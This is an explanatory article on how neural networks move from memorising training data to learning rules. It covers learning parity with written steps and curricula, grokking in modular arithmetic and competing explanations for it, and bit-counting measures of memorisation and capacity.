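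Language models can write out such steps before they answer. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better error bound for the full parity when a transformer learns to write the steps than when it has to answer at once. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested small transformers on a family of tasks that generalise parity, in which the model multiplies a sequence of elements from a finite group. Models that learned to write the running product solved sequences of every length from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased the written steps before the answer, accuracy fell to chance. These models had learned a rule for each step but couldn't apply it to the whole sequence without writing.

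The steps also need to be consistent. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) proved that learning can become computationally hard again if the worked examples come from two sources that reach the same answers by different steps. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and covers chains of simple threshold rules, not parity.

### Taking the steps away again

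A network trained with intermediate steps can sometimes learn to work without them. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, trained a small fully connected network on the parity of 12 out of 25 bits, with 10% of the labels flipped. The input also included 11 hints, the running parities. They replaced the hints with zeros one at a time during training, then tested the network with no hints. It had learned the parity, whereas a network trained without hints from the start failed. Mixing all the stages together at random also worked, so the order of the stages was not essential.

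This is good evidence that the difficulty is in finding the weights. The final network gets the same 25 bits as the one that failed, and it computes the parity directly.

Tsilivis and colleagues also proved that a simplified transformer can learn a parity of $k$ bits in this way, with one stage per bit, and then compute it correctly on every possible input. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) has a similar theorem in which learning takes only $\log_2 k$ stages, or seven for 128 bits.

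The results were less clear-cut when Tsilivis and colleagues trained ordinary transformers to add numbers modulo $n$ over 15 to 25 steps. Many of the models that had learned to skip the written steps did well on new sequences from the same source. On sequences with a different distribution of totals, they succeeded much less often than models that still wrote the steps. Some had apparently learned something that works on typical inputs but isn't the full rule.

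### Ordered lessons

Only someone who already knows the method can label its intermediate steps. A curriculum, which moves from easy examples to harder ones, requires less knowledge of the method. Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, tried this on the parity of 10 out of 20 bits. In the first lesson only the first bit varied, in the second the first two, and so on up to all 20. The only label was the final answer, but before answering, the transformer could produce one extra internal vector per lesson and use these vectors as notes.

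With both the lessons and the notes, accuracy stayed nearly perfect through all 20 lessons. With the lessons alone, accuracy fell steadily as the lessons involved more bits. A model with neither stayed at 50%. The notes probably matter because they let the model keep the parity of the earlier bits, so that each lesson adds at most one multiplication.

In *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain why lessons can greatly reduce the number of attempts a model needs. Suppose a pretrained model is rewarded only for a correct chain of steps. If it has a 1 in 20 chance of guessing each step and the task has 10 steps, it will guess the whole chain about once in $20^{10}$, or roughly $10^{13}$, attempts. If it learns one step per lesson, it needs roughly 20 attempts per lesson, or 200 in total. This reduction depends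 on each lesson being only slightly harder than the last.

Gatmiry and colleagues also found a clear case of memorisation on a task other than parity. The input was a list of connections between 40 points, and the model had to identify which of two points was reachable from a given start. They matched the two candidates so that counting connections wouldn't reveal the answer. A transformer that trained on 100,000 examples and answered directly reached a training loss of 0.009, but its accuracy on fresh examples was 48.3%, against 50% for guessing. The lessons alone gave 49.0% and the notes alone gave 47.8%. Training on written-out paths, which supply the intermediate steps, reached only 63.5%. With lessons and notes together, the same architecture reached 99.9%.

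## Test error that falls long after training error

Gradient descent sometimes finds a rule only long after the network has memorised its training examples. On modular arithmetic, a network can reach zero training error, do little better than guessing on problems it hasn't trained on for thousands of further steps, and then learn to solve nearly all of them. Power and colleagues, who first reported this in 2022, called it grokking.

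### Memorised in a thousand steps, learned in a million

Power and colleagues' most extreme example is division modulo 97. Dividing $x$ by $y$ here means finding the number that gives $x$ when multiplied by $y$, so 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps round to 1. They trained a transformer with about 400,000 weights on half of the 9,312 possible problems, and it got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. The test error barely changed until about step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to approach zero.

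The test loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell. Someone who stopped training at step 50,000, fifty times as many steps as the network needed to fit the training data, would have seen a rising test loss and a test error near chance, as they would with a network trained on random labels.

The length of the delay depends on how much of the table is in the training set. On another task, combining rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the training set held 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%, so removing five points would multiply it by five to eight. The time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps throughout. With much larger training sets, training and test error fell almost together.

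### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out how their transformer adds modulo 113 once its test error has fallen. For a frequency $k$, it turns each number $a$ into the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and full turns make no difference to the result, just as multiples of 113 make no difference modulo 113.

At $k = 14$, each step from one number to the next is a turn of 44.6 degrees. The number 100 is at 140.2 degrees and 50 is at 70.1 degrees. Their sum is 210.3 degrees, which is the angle of 37, the correct answer to 100 + 50.

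The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine. If $\theta$ is the angle of $a$ and $\varphi$ the angle of $b$, it combines them using the standard identities

$$\begin{aligned}\cos(\theta+\varphi) &= \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi\\ \sin(\theta+\varphi) &= \sin\theta\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\sin\varphi\end{aligned}$$

The last layer then gives each possible answer $c$ a score (or logit) of approximately

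$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are positive constants. Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer, so the score peaks there.

A single frequency would make the peak too flat. At $k = 14$, the wrong answers 29 and 45 score 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer, 37, which scores 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal constants, 37 would score 5, and the best wrong answers, 21 and 53, would score about 2.6.

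This formula has only five fitted constants and accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Test loss fell by about 80% when the formula's scores replaced the network's. Nanda and colleagues also removed the five frequencies from the last hidden layer, and the loss rose to 7.6 bits, worse than the 6.82 bits of uniform guessing. This is the strongest evidence, because it shows that the network depends on these frequencies and doesn't merely contain them.

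Other networks may add in a different way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which one-layer fully connected networks used every available frequency (56 for a modulus of 113) and changing the training settings led to different mechanisms. Zero test error on all the sums left out of training shows that a network computes the rule, but doesn't show which method it uses.

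### The rule forms while test error is still high

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could go back through training and look for them with two measurements. In the first, they removed the five frequencies from the network's scores and measured the loss on the training set. Memorised answers should survive this because they are spread over many frequencies, while answers from the trigonometric method should not. In the second, they kept only the five frequencies.

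| Steps | Phase | Test loss | Training loss without the five frequencies | Loss with only the five frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | Formation of the method | High | Rises | Starts to fall |
| 9,400–14,000 | Clean-up | Falls suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, the training loss and test loss were flat while the network relied increasingly on the trigonometric method to answer the training sums. The test error probably stayed high because the memorised part of the network still added large, wrong scores on sums outside the training set. The error fell once weight decay had removed most of that part.

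*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also describes three stages for two-layer networks, with weight decay pruning the frequencies that the final network doesn't use. Google's PAIR research team examined the weights of a small model and found that most moved smoothly from the memorising solution to the general one. The sudden drop in test error came when weight decay pruned the last connections to irrelevant input digits.

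These measurements are more useful for explaining a past run than for forecasting a new one, because they require the frequencies of the finished network, which nobody knows during training. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the test error will fall.

### Smaller weights for the same answers

The training loss is already close to zero when the rule starts to form, so something else must favour the rule. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that it is weight decay. In their setup, training minimises

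$$L(w) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy, $\lVert w\rVert$ is the overall size of the weights, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the weight decay. Suppose that the memorising part of a network needs weights of size 30 to give every correct answer a lead of 8, and that the trigonometric part needs only 20. The cross-entropy is the same, but the penalty is $450\alpha$ for the first and $200\alpha$ for the second. Gradient descent can therefore lower the total by strengthening the second part and weakening the first. The test error falls late because the memorising part is quicker to learn.

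Their argument also predicts that the outcome depends on the amount of data. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, whereas the rule already covers them. Below some critical number of examples, memorising should need smaller weights than the rule does, so training should favour memorisation.

Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. As the number of examples grew, networks trained on random labels needed larger weights to produce the same scores, while networks that used the trigonometric method did not. They then continued training networks that had learned the rule from the full table, using only a small part of it. When that part was below the critical size, test accuracy fell to almost zero, which they call ungrokking. The strength of the weight decay did not affect the size at which this happened, again as they had predicted.

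When the training set is near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of memorisation and concept learning. Of 200 networks trained on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, at least six settled at a middling test accuracy long after fitting the training set, including one that reached 83%. This is weaker evidence for the theory, which allowed for such cases but didn't require them.

Grokking can happen without any weight decay, which is the main objection to Varma and colleagues' explanation. Power and colleagues used none in their division example. They also found that pulling the weights towards their starting values helped networks to generalise, though less than pulling them towards zero. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent has some other tendency with an effect similar to weight decay. They also do not explain why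 the rule takes longer to learn.

### From fixed to learned features

In 2024, Kumar et al. and Lyu et al. offered a different explanation. In the very wide networks that Du et al. analysed, the weights barely change during training, so the network behaves almost like a linear model whose features are fixed by the random starting weights. These features can be enough to fit the training set even if they are no use on new examples. On this view, a network groks when it stops relying on the features it started with and begins to learn new ones.

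This explanation accounts for grokking in shallow networks trained with a squared loss and no weight decay. It also fits the fact that larger starting weights lengthen the delay. *Omnigrok* (2022) used an unusual setup to produce grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, although the effect was weaker than on arithmetic. Varma and colleagues attribute the delay in those experiments to very large starting weights.

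Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, point out that the explanation doesn't account for why modular arithmetic should keep a network on fixed features, or why deeper networks and networks trained with cross-entropy often need weight decay to move away from them. In the squared-loss setting, the networks they tried with more than one hidden layer did not generalise.

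### When the softmax stops working

Prieto and colleagues trace both problems to the growth of the scores after the network fits the training data perfectly. They found that the weight updates soon pointed mostly in the direction that scales up all the scores, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layer. Most of each update then enlarges the scores, and little of it helps the network find the rule.

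Without weight decay, the scores grow until the arithmetic fails. The softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, adds up the exponentials of all the scores. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than $2^{-23}$ to 1 leaves it at 1. Once the correct answer leads every other by about 16, the other terms therefore disappear from the sum. The computed probability is exactly 1, the loss is exactly 0, and so is the gradient for the correct answer's score. (*Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) distinguishes this failure, called absorption, from underflow, in which very small numbers round to zero.)

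To test this, Prieto and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 40% of the sums modulo 113, without weight decay. With the ordinary softmax, its test accuracy stayed at chance. When they replaced the softmax's exponential with a function that grows only linearly for positive scores, the same network learned the rule, even as its weights grew substantially. In another experiment, they removed the part of each gradient that points along the current weights. A transformer trained this way on subtraction reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first going through a period of memorising.

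Grokking therefore doesn't require shrinking weights, so the efficiency argument can't fully explain it. But Prieto and colleagues mostly explain what keeps a network from generalising. They say less about why the remaining part of the gradient leads to the rule, and don't settle why the change is so sudden. The two explanations are compatible, since weight decay also counteracts the growth of the scores. For runs with weight decay, Varma and colleagues have the better evidence for why the rule replaces memorisation, because they correctly predicted ungrokking. For runs without it, the numerical failure is the most convincing explanation of why so many never generalise.

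### Time to memorise against time to generalise

These explanations leave open how large a network must be to grok. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that a network groks only if it can memorise its training set faster than it can learn the rule. Having enough capacity to memorise the set is not sufficient.

They trained small transformers on half of all the division problems for each of ten primes between 97 and 139. For each network size, they measured the time to generalise as the number of passes through the data until test accuracy reached 99%. They measured the time to memorise as the number of passes the same network needed to get 99% of an equally large dataset right when its inputs and labels were random, so that there was no rule to learn. They ran ten networks of each size with different random seeds, and counted grokking as consistent only if all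 ten fitted the training set before they generalised.

The smallest networks fitted neither the training nor the test problems within the time allowed. Medium-sized networks generalised without delay, even when their capacity, which Song and Ye estimate in bits per weight, was well above what memorising the training set would take. Larger networks memorised the training set first and generalised later.

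Larger networks do both things faster, but the time to memorise falls more steeply. It depends almost entirely on the share $f$ of the network's capacity that the random dataset takes up, and is roughly

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12\,e^{11.1 f}$$

passes. A dataset that fills a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes to memorise, and one that fills half takes about 3,100. At some size, the time to memorise drops below the time to generalise. Across the ten primes, the rank correlation between this crossing point and the size at which consistent grokking began was 0.988. The match isn't exact, because grokking typically began at a size about 32% below the crossing.

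The crossing point also predicted the onset better than either the prime or the capacity alone. But part of the agreement follows from the method, because the time to generalise and the delay come from the same runs. The offset changed with the training settings, and the results for different depths and starting weights were inconclusive.

Song and Ye next asked what would happen with larger primes. They fitted one formula to each time:

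$$T_{\text{gen}} = A\,p^{-0.45}P^{-1.11}, \qquad T_{\text{mem}} = B\,e^{15.5 f}$$

Here $p$ is the prime, $P$ the number of weights, and $A$ and $B$ are constants. The exponent in the second formula differs from the earlier one because it comes from a fit to a narrower range. As $P$ grows, $T_{\text{gen}}$ keeps falling, while $T_{\text{mem}}$ levels off at about three passes. The two curves therefore cross twice, and memorisation is faster only for sizes between the crossings. A larger prime means a larger table, which takes longer to memorise, so the crossings move closer together. They meet at a prime of about 168, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193. For larger primes, the formulas predict that networks will not grok consistently at any size.

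The prediction was roughly right. Song and Ye found five exceptions, at the primes 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199. Some individual networks still memorised first. At 199, 30 of 190 did, but never all ten of the same size.

These delays are much shorter than the one in Power and colleagues' division example. Near the onset of grokking they last only a few passes, and where the two fitted curves meet, both times are about nine passes. Song and Ye's results are therefore better evidence about which process finishes first than about why the wait can be a thousand times as long as the time to memorise. Wang and colleagues' image generators showed a similar competition, but they often learned the rule first.

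### How much each setting matters

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured how the time to generalise depends on the settings. The experiment covered 384 combinations of network width $H$, training share $D$, learning rate (step size) $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, for addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. The networks were fully connected, with two hidden layers. In the 297 runs that reached 95% test accuracy, the time this took was roughly

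$$T \propto H^{-0.27}\,D^{-2.04}\,\eta^{-0.50}\,\lambda^{-0.64}$$

Doubling the share of data used for training made test error fall about 4.1 times sooner. Doubling the weight decay made it fall 1.6 times sooner, doubling the learning rate 1.4 times, and doubling the width 1.2 times.

The formula explains 73% of the variance in the logarithm of the time, so it summarises these runs and shouldn't be treated as a general law. It predicts that cutting the training share from 30% to 29% adds about 7% to the time. Power and colleagues saw increases of 40% to 50% on their task, which suggests the dependence is much steeper when there is barely enough data. The small effect of width may not carry over either, since in Song and Ye's fit for transformers, doubling the number of weights more than halves the time to generalise.

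Weight decay also affects whether the test error falls at all. Nearly all of Kataria's networks generalised within 150,000 steps at a weight decay of 1 or more, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that there is a critical strength near 1. But Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, put the threshold for small transformers at about 0.016, and nearly all of them generalised at 0.1. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 2 cut the time they took to generalise from 1,090 passes through the training data to 83, but training collapsed at 10. The right amount of weight decay evidently depends on the network and the training procedure.

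### Double descent

Test error can also rise and then fall as the network gets larger, a pattern known as double descent. The peak comes near the size at which the network can only just fit every training example. At that size, few settings of the weights fit all the examples, so fitting any wrong or unusual labels often makes the network's answers to other inputs worse. A much larger network has many ways to fit the same examples, and gradient descent tends to find one that harms those other answers less. Belkin and colleagues described this pattern in 2019, and Nakkiran and colleagues showed in 2020 that it can also occur over the course of training. The rise and fall of the test loss in Power and colleagues' division example is a case of double descent during training.

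Comparing networks of only two sizes can therefore be misleading. If the larger one is near the peak, a reader might conclude from its higher test error that extra weights only encourage memorisation, even though a still larger network would do better than both.

### One test at one moment

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained five networks with the same settings on the same 20% of the sums modulo 97. Only the random seed differed. All five had fitted the training set by step 2,000. They reached 99% test accuracy at these times:

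| Seed | Steps to 99% test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 34,000 |
| 1 | 22,000 |
| 2 | 28,000 |
| 3 | Not within 400,000 |
| 4 | 212,000 |

At step 30,000, two of the networks had learned the rule and three had not. At step 100,000, the networks with seeds 3 and 4 were both still below the threshold, and nobody could have predicted from their training error that one of them would later cross it.

A high test error at one point in training shows that the network doesn't yet answer new problems correctly, but not whether the rule is forming or ever will. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the rule was forming for 8,000 steps while test error stayed high. Power and colleagues' networks didn't learn the operation $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97 within 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. The result also doesn't carry over to networks of other sizes, since Song and Ye's medium-sized networks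 generalised at once on tasks that larger ones memorised first.

In a run that Manir and Rupa describe in detail, test accuracy stayed at about 19.9% for thousands of steps before it rose. Guessing among 97 answers is right only about 1% of the time, so this was well above chance, although they call it near chance. Their network probably adds together the representations of the two numbers at the start and so ignores their order. It could then get about 20% of the test sums right from memory, because it had trained on the same sums with the numbers swapped.

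A low test error may not last either. Verma trained 20 transformers for 20,000 passes, far longer than they needed to learn the rule, and four had lost their high test accuracy by the end.

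## Stored information: counting the bits

Memorised labels usually take far more bits to store than a rule, so the amount of information in a network's weights can help show whether it has memorised its training data or learned a rule. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain 50,000 × $\log_2 10$ = 166,096 bits. A parity rule on the 13 by 13 grid takes only 169 bits, one per square to record whether that square counts. Picking out one rule of the form $ax + by + c$ modulo 113 takes about 20 bits. Even with instructions for applying it, such a rule might need only a few hundred bits.

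No storage scheme can shrink random labels much. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, give the standard counting argument that there are far fewer short programs than possible lists of labels. Fewer than one list in a million can be compressed by more than 21 bits from the full 166,096. A network that reproduces all 50,000 random labels must therefore store practically all of those bits.

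### Bits saved on the training set

A simple way to count what a network has stored about $n$ labelled examples is to add up the bits it saves on them. Song and Ye use the formula

$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\log_2 V + \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)\right)$$

where $V$ is the number of possible labels and $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct one. Without the network, it takes $\log_2 V$ bits to write down each label. With the network's predictions, it takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is the cross-entropy on that example. For ten labels, a probability of 0.9 on the correct label saves 3.17 bits, a probability of 0.1 saves nothing, and a probability of 0.01 wastes 3.32 bits.

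The formula is a constant minus the total training loss, so it gives the same score to a network that has learned the rule and one that has memorised the answers if both fit the training set equally well. For example, on 3,830 training sums modulo 113, a network that adds perfectly and one that has stored every answer both save 3,830 × 6.82 bits, or about 26,100.

### Subtracting what a reference model predicts

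Morris and colleagues deal with this by comparing the trained model to a reference model of the source of the data. They count whatever the reference model can already predict as generalisation, and call the rest unintended memorisation. Let $X$ be the training data, $\hat\Theta$ the trained model and $\Theta$ the reference. Then

$$\begin{aligned} \text{mem} &= H(X) - H(X \mid \hat\Theta) \\ \text{mem}_U &= H(X \mid \Theta) - H(X \mid \Theta, \hat\Theta) \end{aligned}$$

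Here $H(X)$ is the average number of bits needed to describe the data, and $H(X \mid \Theta)$ is the average number needed by someone who already has the reference model. The first line measures all the information the trained model contains about the data, the second measures unintended memorisation, and the difference between them is generalisation.

These are averages over many possible datasets, but a researcher usually has only one dataset and one trained model. For a single training text $x$, Morris and colleagues therefore estimate the unintended memorisation as

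$$\log_2 \frac{\max\{p(x \mid \hat\theta),\ p(x \mid \theta)\}}{p(x \mid \theta)}$$

If the reference model gives a text a probability of $2^{-200}$ and the trained model gives it $2^{-150}$, the trained model has memorised 50 bits of it. If the trained model gives the text a lower probability than the reference model does, the memorisation counts as zero bits.

The choice of reference model can change the result completely. Suppose a training text states the 31 digits of $2^{100}$. A reference model that can multiply gives those digits a probability close to 1, so a trained model that prints them counts as having memorised almost nothing. If the reference treats all digits as equally likely, the same trained model scores about 103 bits. The right reference is clear for arithmetic, but nobody has the true source of ordinary text, so the reference there is just another trained model.

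The subtraction can also remove too much. In modular addition the rule determines every label, so a reference model that can add gives every correct answer a probability of 1. That leaves no bits to count as memorised, so a network that stores a table of correct answers scores zero, the same as a network that has learned the rule. Language models partly avoid this problem because they predict the whole text of a sum, including the two numbers being added, which no rule determines. A model that gives its training sums a higher probability than other sums has therefore stored something about them.

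### Capacity for random strings

When the data are random, the reference model is certain. Morris and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers with 100,000 to 20 million weights on strings of 64 tokens. They drew each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token contains 11 bits and each string 704. No rule can help predict the strings, so every bit that a model saves is memorised.

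Models with enough capacity stored small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total number of stored bits levelled off, and Morris and colleagues took the highest total as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million weights stored at most about 25 million bits, the content of about 35,700 strings. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of weights, at about 3.6 bits per weight.

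These models used 16 bits of computer memory for each weight. Doubling that to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so the models used almost none of the extra precision to store information.

Morris and colleagues checked the capacity estimate by varying the length of the strings while keeping their number at 4,096. A model should then store the whole dataset or as much as its capacity allows, whichever is smaller. With 16 tokens per string, the data contained 721,000 bits and the model stored 715,000. With 256 tokens per string, the data contained 11.5 million bits and the model stored 2.44 million, close to the predicted 2.45 million.

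The figure is only a lower limit on what the weights could hold, because gradient descent may not find the best way to use them. It ranged from about 2.9 to 3.9 bits per weight across 16-bit models of different shapes.

Song and Ye used the same approach on their small transformers and found a capacity of only 0.785 bits per weight. They trained with dropout and strong weight decay, both of which work against memorisation, and stopped each run once the training loss had levelled off. Their models also predicted a single label for each example, whereas those of Morris and colleagues predicted every token. No experiment shows how much each difference matters. But capacity isn't a fixed property of transformers, and a figure from one training procedure may be badly wrong for another.

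### Storing half of a division table

With a capacity figure for the right training procedure, one can work out how large a network must be to store a given training set. There are 113 × 112 = 12,656 possible divisions modulo 113, since dividing by zero is not allowed. Song and Ye train on half of them, or 6,328. Their models choose between 115 symbols (the 113 numbers, a division sign and an equals sign), so a random label contains $\log_2 115$ = 6.85 bits. The whole set then contains

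$$6{,}328 \times \log_2 115 \approx 43{,}300 \text{ bits}$$

At 0.785 bits per weight, storing it takes about 55,000 weights. At 3.6 bits per weight, it would take only about 12,000.

For several primes, including 113, the smallest networks that solved nearly all the training and test problems had slightly fewer weights than this calculation requires, which suggests they had learned something more compact than a table. This is modest evidence on its own, because 0.785 is an average from a fitted line, not a strict limit, but it agrees with the networks' low test error.

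Above 55,000 weights, the calculation can't say what a network has done, because a network with room for the table need not store it.

### When text outgrows the capacity

Morris and colleagues also trained models on web text, which they split into 64-token passages and cleared of duplicates. Their reference was either a model of the same size trained on all the available text or a larger model that predicted the text better. With the larger model as the reference, total unintended memorisation rose with dataset size until the trained model was close to its capacity, and then fell.

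The loss on new text changed at about the same point. It rose as the information in the dataset approached the model's capacity and fell quickly once the data exceeded it, which is a form of double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without enough room to store passages separately has to store what they have in common.

This is a plausible account of their results, but running out of capacity can't be the only reason networks learn rules, because Song and Ye's networks often learned to divide with plenty of capacity to spare. The measured fall in memorisation also partly reflects the choice of reference model. A small model trained on a lot of text predicts most passages less well than the larger reference model does, and those passages score zero even if the small model has stored something about them.

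Even models trained beyond their capacity still memorised some passages heavily, mostly those with the rarest words. Of the 20 most memorised passages in one model, 17 contained text in languages other than English, and the model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full when given only its first token.

Counting bits can also correct the impression given by testing whether a model can complete a training passage. With very small training sets, the models could complete every passage from its first 32 tokens. With the largest sets, they still completed some, but they completed new passages just as often, so this was no evidence of memorisation. In other cases, a model never completed a training passage, yet its loss on the training passages was low enough to distinguish them from new ones almost perfectly.

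### From stored bits to test error

There is a mathematical link between the information in the weights and the generalisation gap. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that, for error rates, the average gap satisfies

$$|\text{test error} - \text{training error}| \le \sqrt{\frac{I}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $I$ is the mutual information between the training set and the weights, measured in nats. This is the amount that the weights reveal about the training set to someone who already knows the source of the data.

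The proof compares a network's error on its training set with its error on a second set of $n$ examples drawn independently from the same source. The error on the second set equals the true test error on average, with a standard deviation of at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, or 0.22 percentage points for 50,000 examples. The training error can be much lower because the weights depend on the training examples. Xu and Raginsky show that $I$ nats of stored information can shift the average error by at most $\sqrt{2I}$ times $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, which gives the formula above.

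For 50,000 examples, the bound gives these limits:

| Information in the weights | In nats | Largest possible average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 361 bits | 250 | 5 points |
| 2,930 bits | 2,031 | 14.25 points |
| 166,096 bits | 115,129 | 107 points |

The gap is therefore certain to be less than 5 points if the weights contain less than 250 nats about the training set. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels contains at least 115,129 nats, so the bound on its gap is above 100 points, which is larger than any possible gap.

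The bound also implies that a large gap requires a minimum amount of stored information. The small Inception network had a gap of 14.25 points after training on the true CIFAR-10 labels. If that gap is typical of the training procedure, the weights must contain at least 2,930 bits about the training set, and possibly far more. This minimum is about 2% of what random labels require.

This measure can distinguish a table from a rule even when both fit the training labels perfectly. The rule for addition modulo 113 is the same whichever sums are in the training set, so we can't use it to work out which ones they were. If training ended with the same weights whichever sums were used, $I$ would be zero. If a network instead stored its 3,830 training sums and guessed the others, we could identify the training sums from the network. Specifying which 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums were used takes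 about 11,200 bits.

A network can store a lot of information without having a large gap between training and test error, because the information may not affect its answers. Suppose a network has learned the rule perfectly, and someone adds weights that record the whole training set but aren't connected to the output. The weights now hold much more information, but the training and test errors stay at zero. The bound depends on all the information the weights hold about the training set, whether or not the network uses it.

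### Noise in the weights

The bound has a serious problem with ordinary networks. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) points out that the mutual information is infinite if the weights and the examples are continuous and training is deterministic. A weight with unlimited decimal places could encode the entire training set, even if only the first few places affect the network's answers. Real computers store a limited number of digits, but even at 32 bits per weight, the bound for the small Inception is far above 100 points.

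Adding random noise to the weights makes the information finite. Suppose that a weight varies between training sets with a standard deviation of 1 and that one adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The weight can then carry at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{1^2}{0.1^2}\right) = 3.3 \text{ bits}$$

With noise of 0.001 the limit is 10 bits, and without noise there is no limit. The amount of stored information therefore depends on the chosen noise level, even if the noise is too small to change any answers. Xu and Raginsky treat noise as part of the learning method. More noise gives a better guarantee about the gap, but too much raises the training error.

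Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, reduce the problem by using the information the weights contain about each example separately. For example, if a single weight is the average of 100 independent, normally distributed numbers, it contains infinitely many bits about the 100 numbers together, because it fixes their sum to unlimited precision. It contains only 0.007 bits about any one of them, because the other 99 are unknown.

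Even when the information is finite, it is hard to measure in a network with millions of weights. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared an existing estimate of this information with the generalisation gap across hundreds of networks trained on CIFAR-10. The correlation was 0.25 for the gap in loss and 0.08 for the gap in error. They attribute the low correlations to the estimate, which approximates the distribution of all the weights by a normal distribution, and don't conclude that stored information is irrelevant.

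### Coding the labels while training

Blier and Ollivier measured information without looking at the weights. In their setup, a sender has both the photos and their labels, a receiver has only the photos, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. Sending a trained network would take far too many bits, since the weights of a good CIFAR-10 classifier take up more than 428 million bits in ordinary 32-bit form, over 2,500 times as many as the labels themselves.

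It is much cheaper to let the receiver train the same network. Both sides start with identical untrained networks and agree on every detail of the training, including the random choices. The sender transmits the first few labels without any compression, and both sides train on them. The sender then uses the network's predictions to compress the next batch of labels, both sides train again on everything sent so far, and so on. If the network retrains after every label, the total length is

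$$L_{\text{seq}} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{k-1}(y_k \mid x_k)$$

where $p_{k-1}$ gives the predictions of the network trained on the first $k-1$ examples. At the end, the receiver has all the labels and can train exactly the same final network.

Blier and Ollivier obtained these results with their best networks:

| Dataset | Labels | Without a network | Sequential code | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
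| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 199,000 bits | 4,100 bits | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 166,000 bits | 45,300 bits | 93.3% |

The CIFAR-10 labels take 0.9 bits each on average, instead of 3.32. The network hasn't yet trained on the labels it helps to compress, so the reduction can only come from generalisation, and random labels would not compress.

Blier and Ollivier estimate how much information about the labels the final weights contain by subtracting the final network's total training loss from the length of the code. For the true CIFAR-10 labels, the estimate is at most 45,300 bits. For memorised random labels, it is at least about 166,000 bits, because the code is no shorter than the labels and the final loss is close to zero.

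They also claim that the weights of a network trained on random labels contain no information. This is true of one experiment, in which they trained a network on MNIST with noisy weights and a penalty for every bit the weights carried. With random labels, this network stored nothing. The claim isn't true of an ordinary network that has memorised its labels, because one could read them all back from its answers. Networks with the same data and architecture can therefore store very different amounts of information, depending on how they are trained.

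Yang and colleagues tested the subtraction on 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The result correlated at 0.92 with the generalisation gap, whether they measured the gap in loss or in error. On CIFAR-100, the correlation across 99 networks was also above 0.9. They also proved that the average result is an upper limit on the average description length of the weights, but only under a condition that nobody can check directly and that can fail when a network memorises heavily.

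The high correlation is partly expected, because the sequential code adds up test losses on successive batches of fresh examples, and subtracting the training loss leaves something close to a generalisation gap. The method is useful because it needs no separate test set, but it isn't independent evidence, as a direct measurement of the weights would be.

### How training affects the length of the code

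The sequential code depends on the learner as well as the data. Blier and Ollivier got a shorter code from the same kind of network when they also trained it on altered copies of the photos and rescaled the signals between its layers. Large networks tend to do badly on the first few batches. Blier and Ollivier's best CIFAR-10 network predicted better than guessing after about 1,000 examples, but its total code became shorter than the uncompressed labels only after about 5,000.

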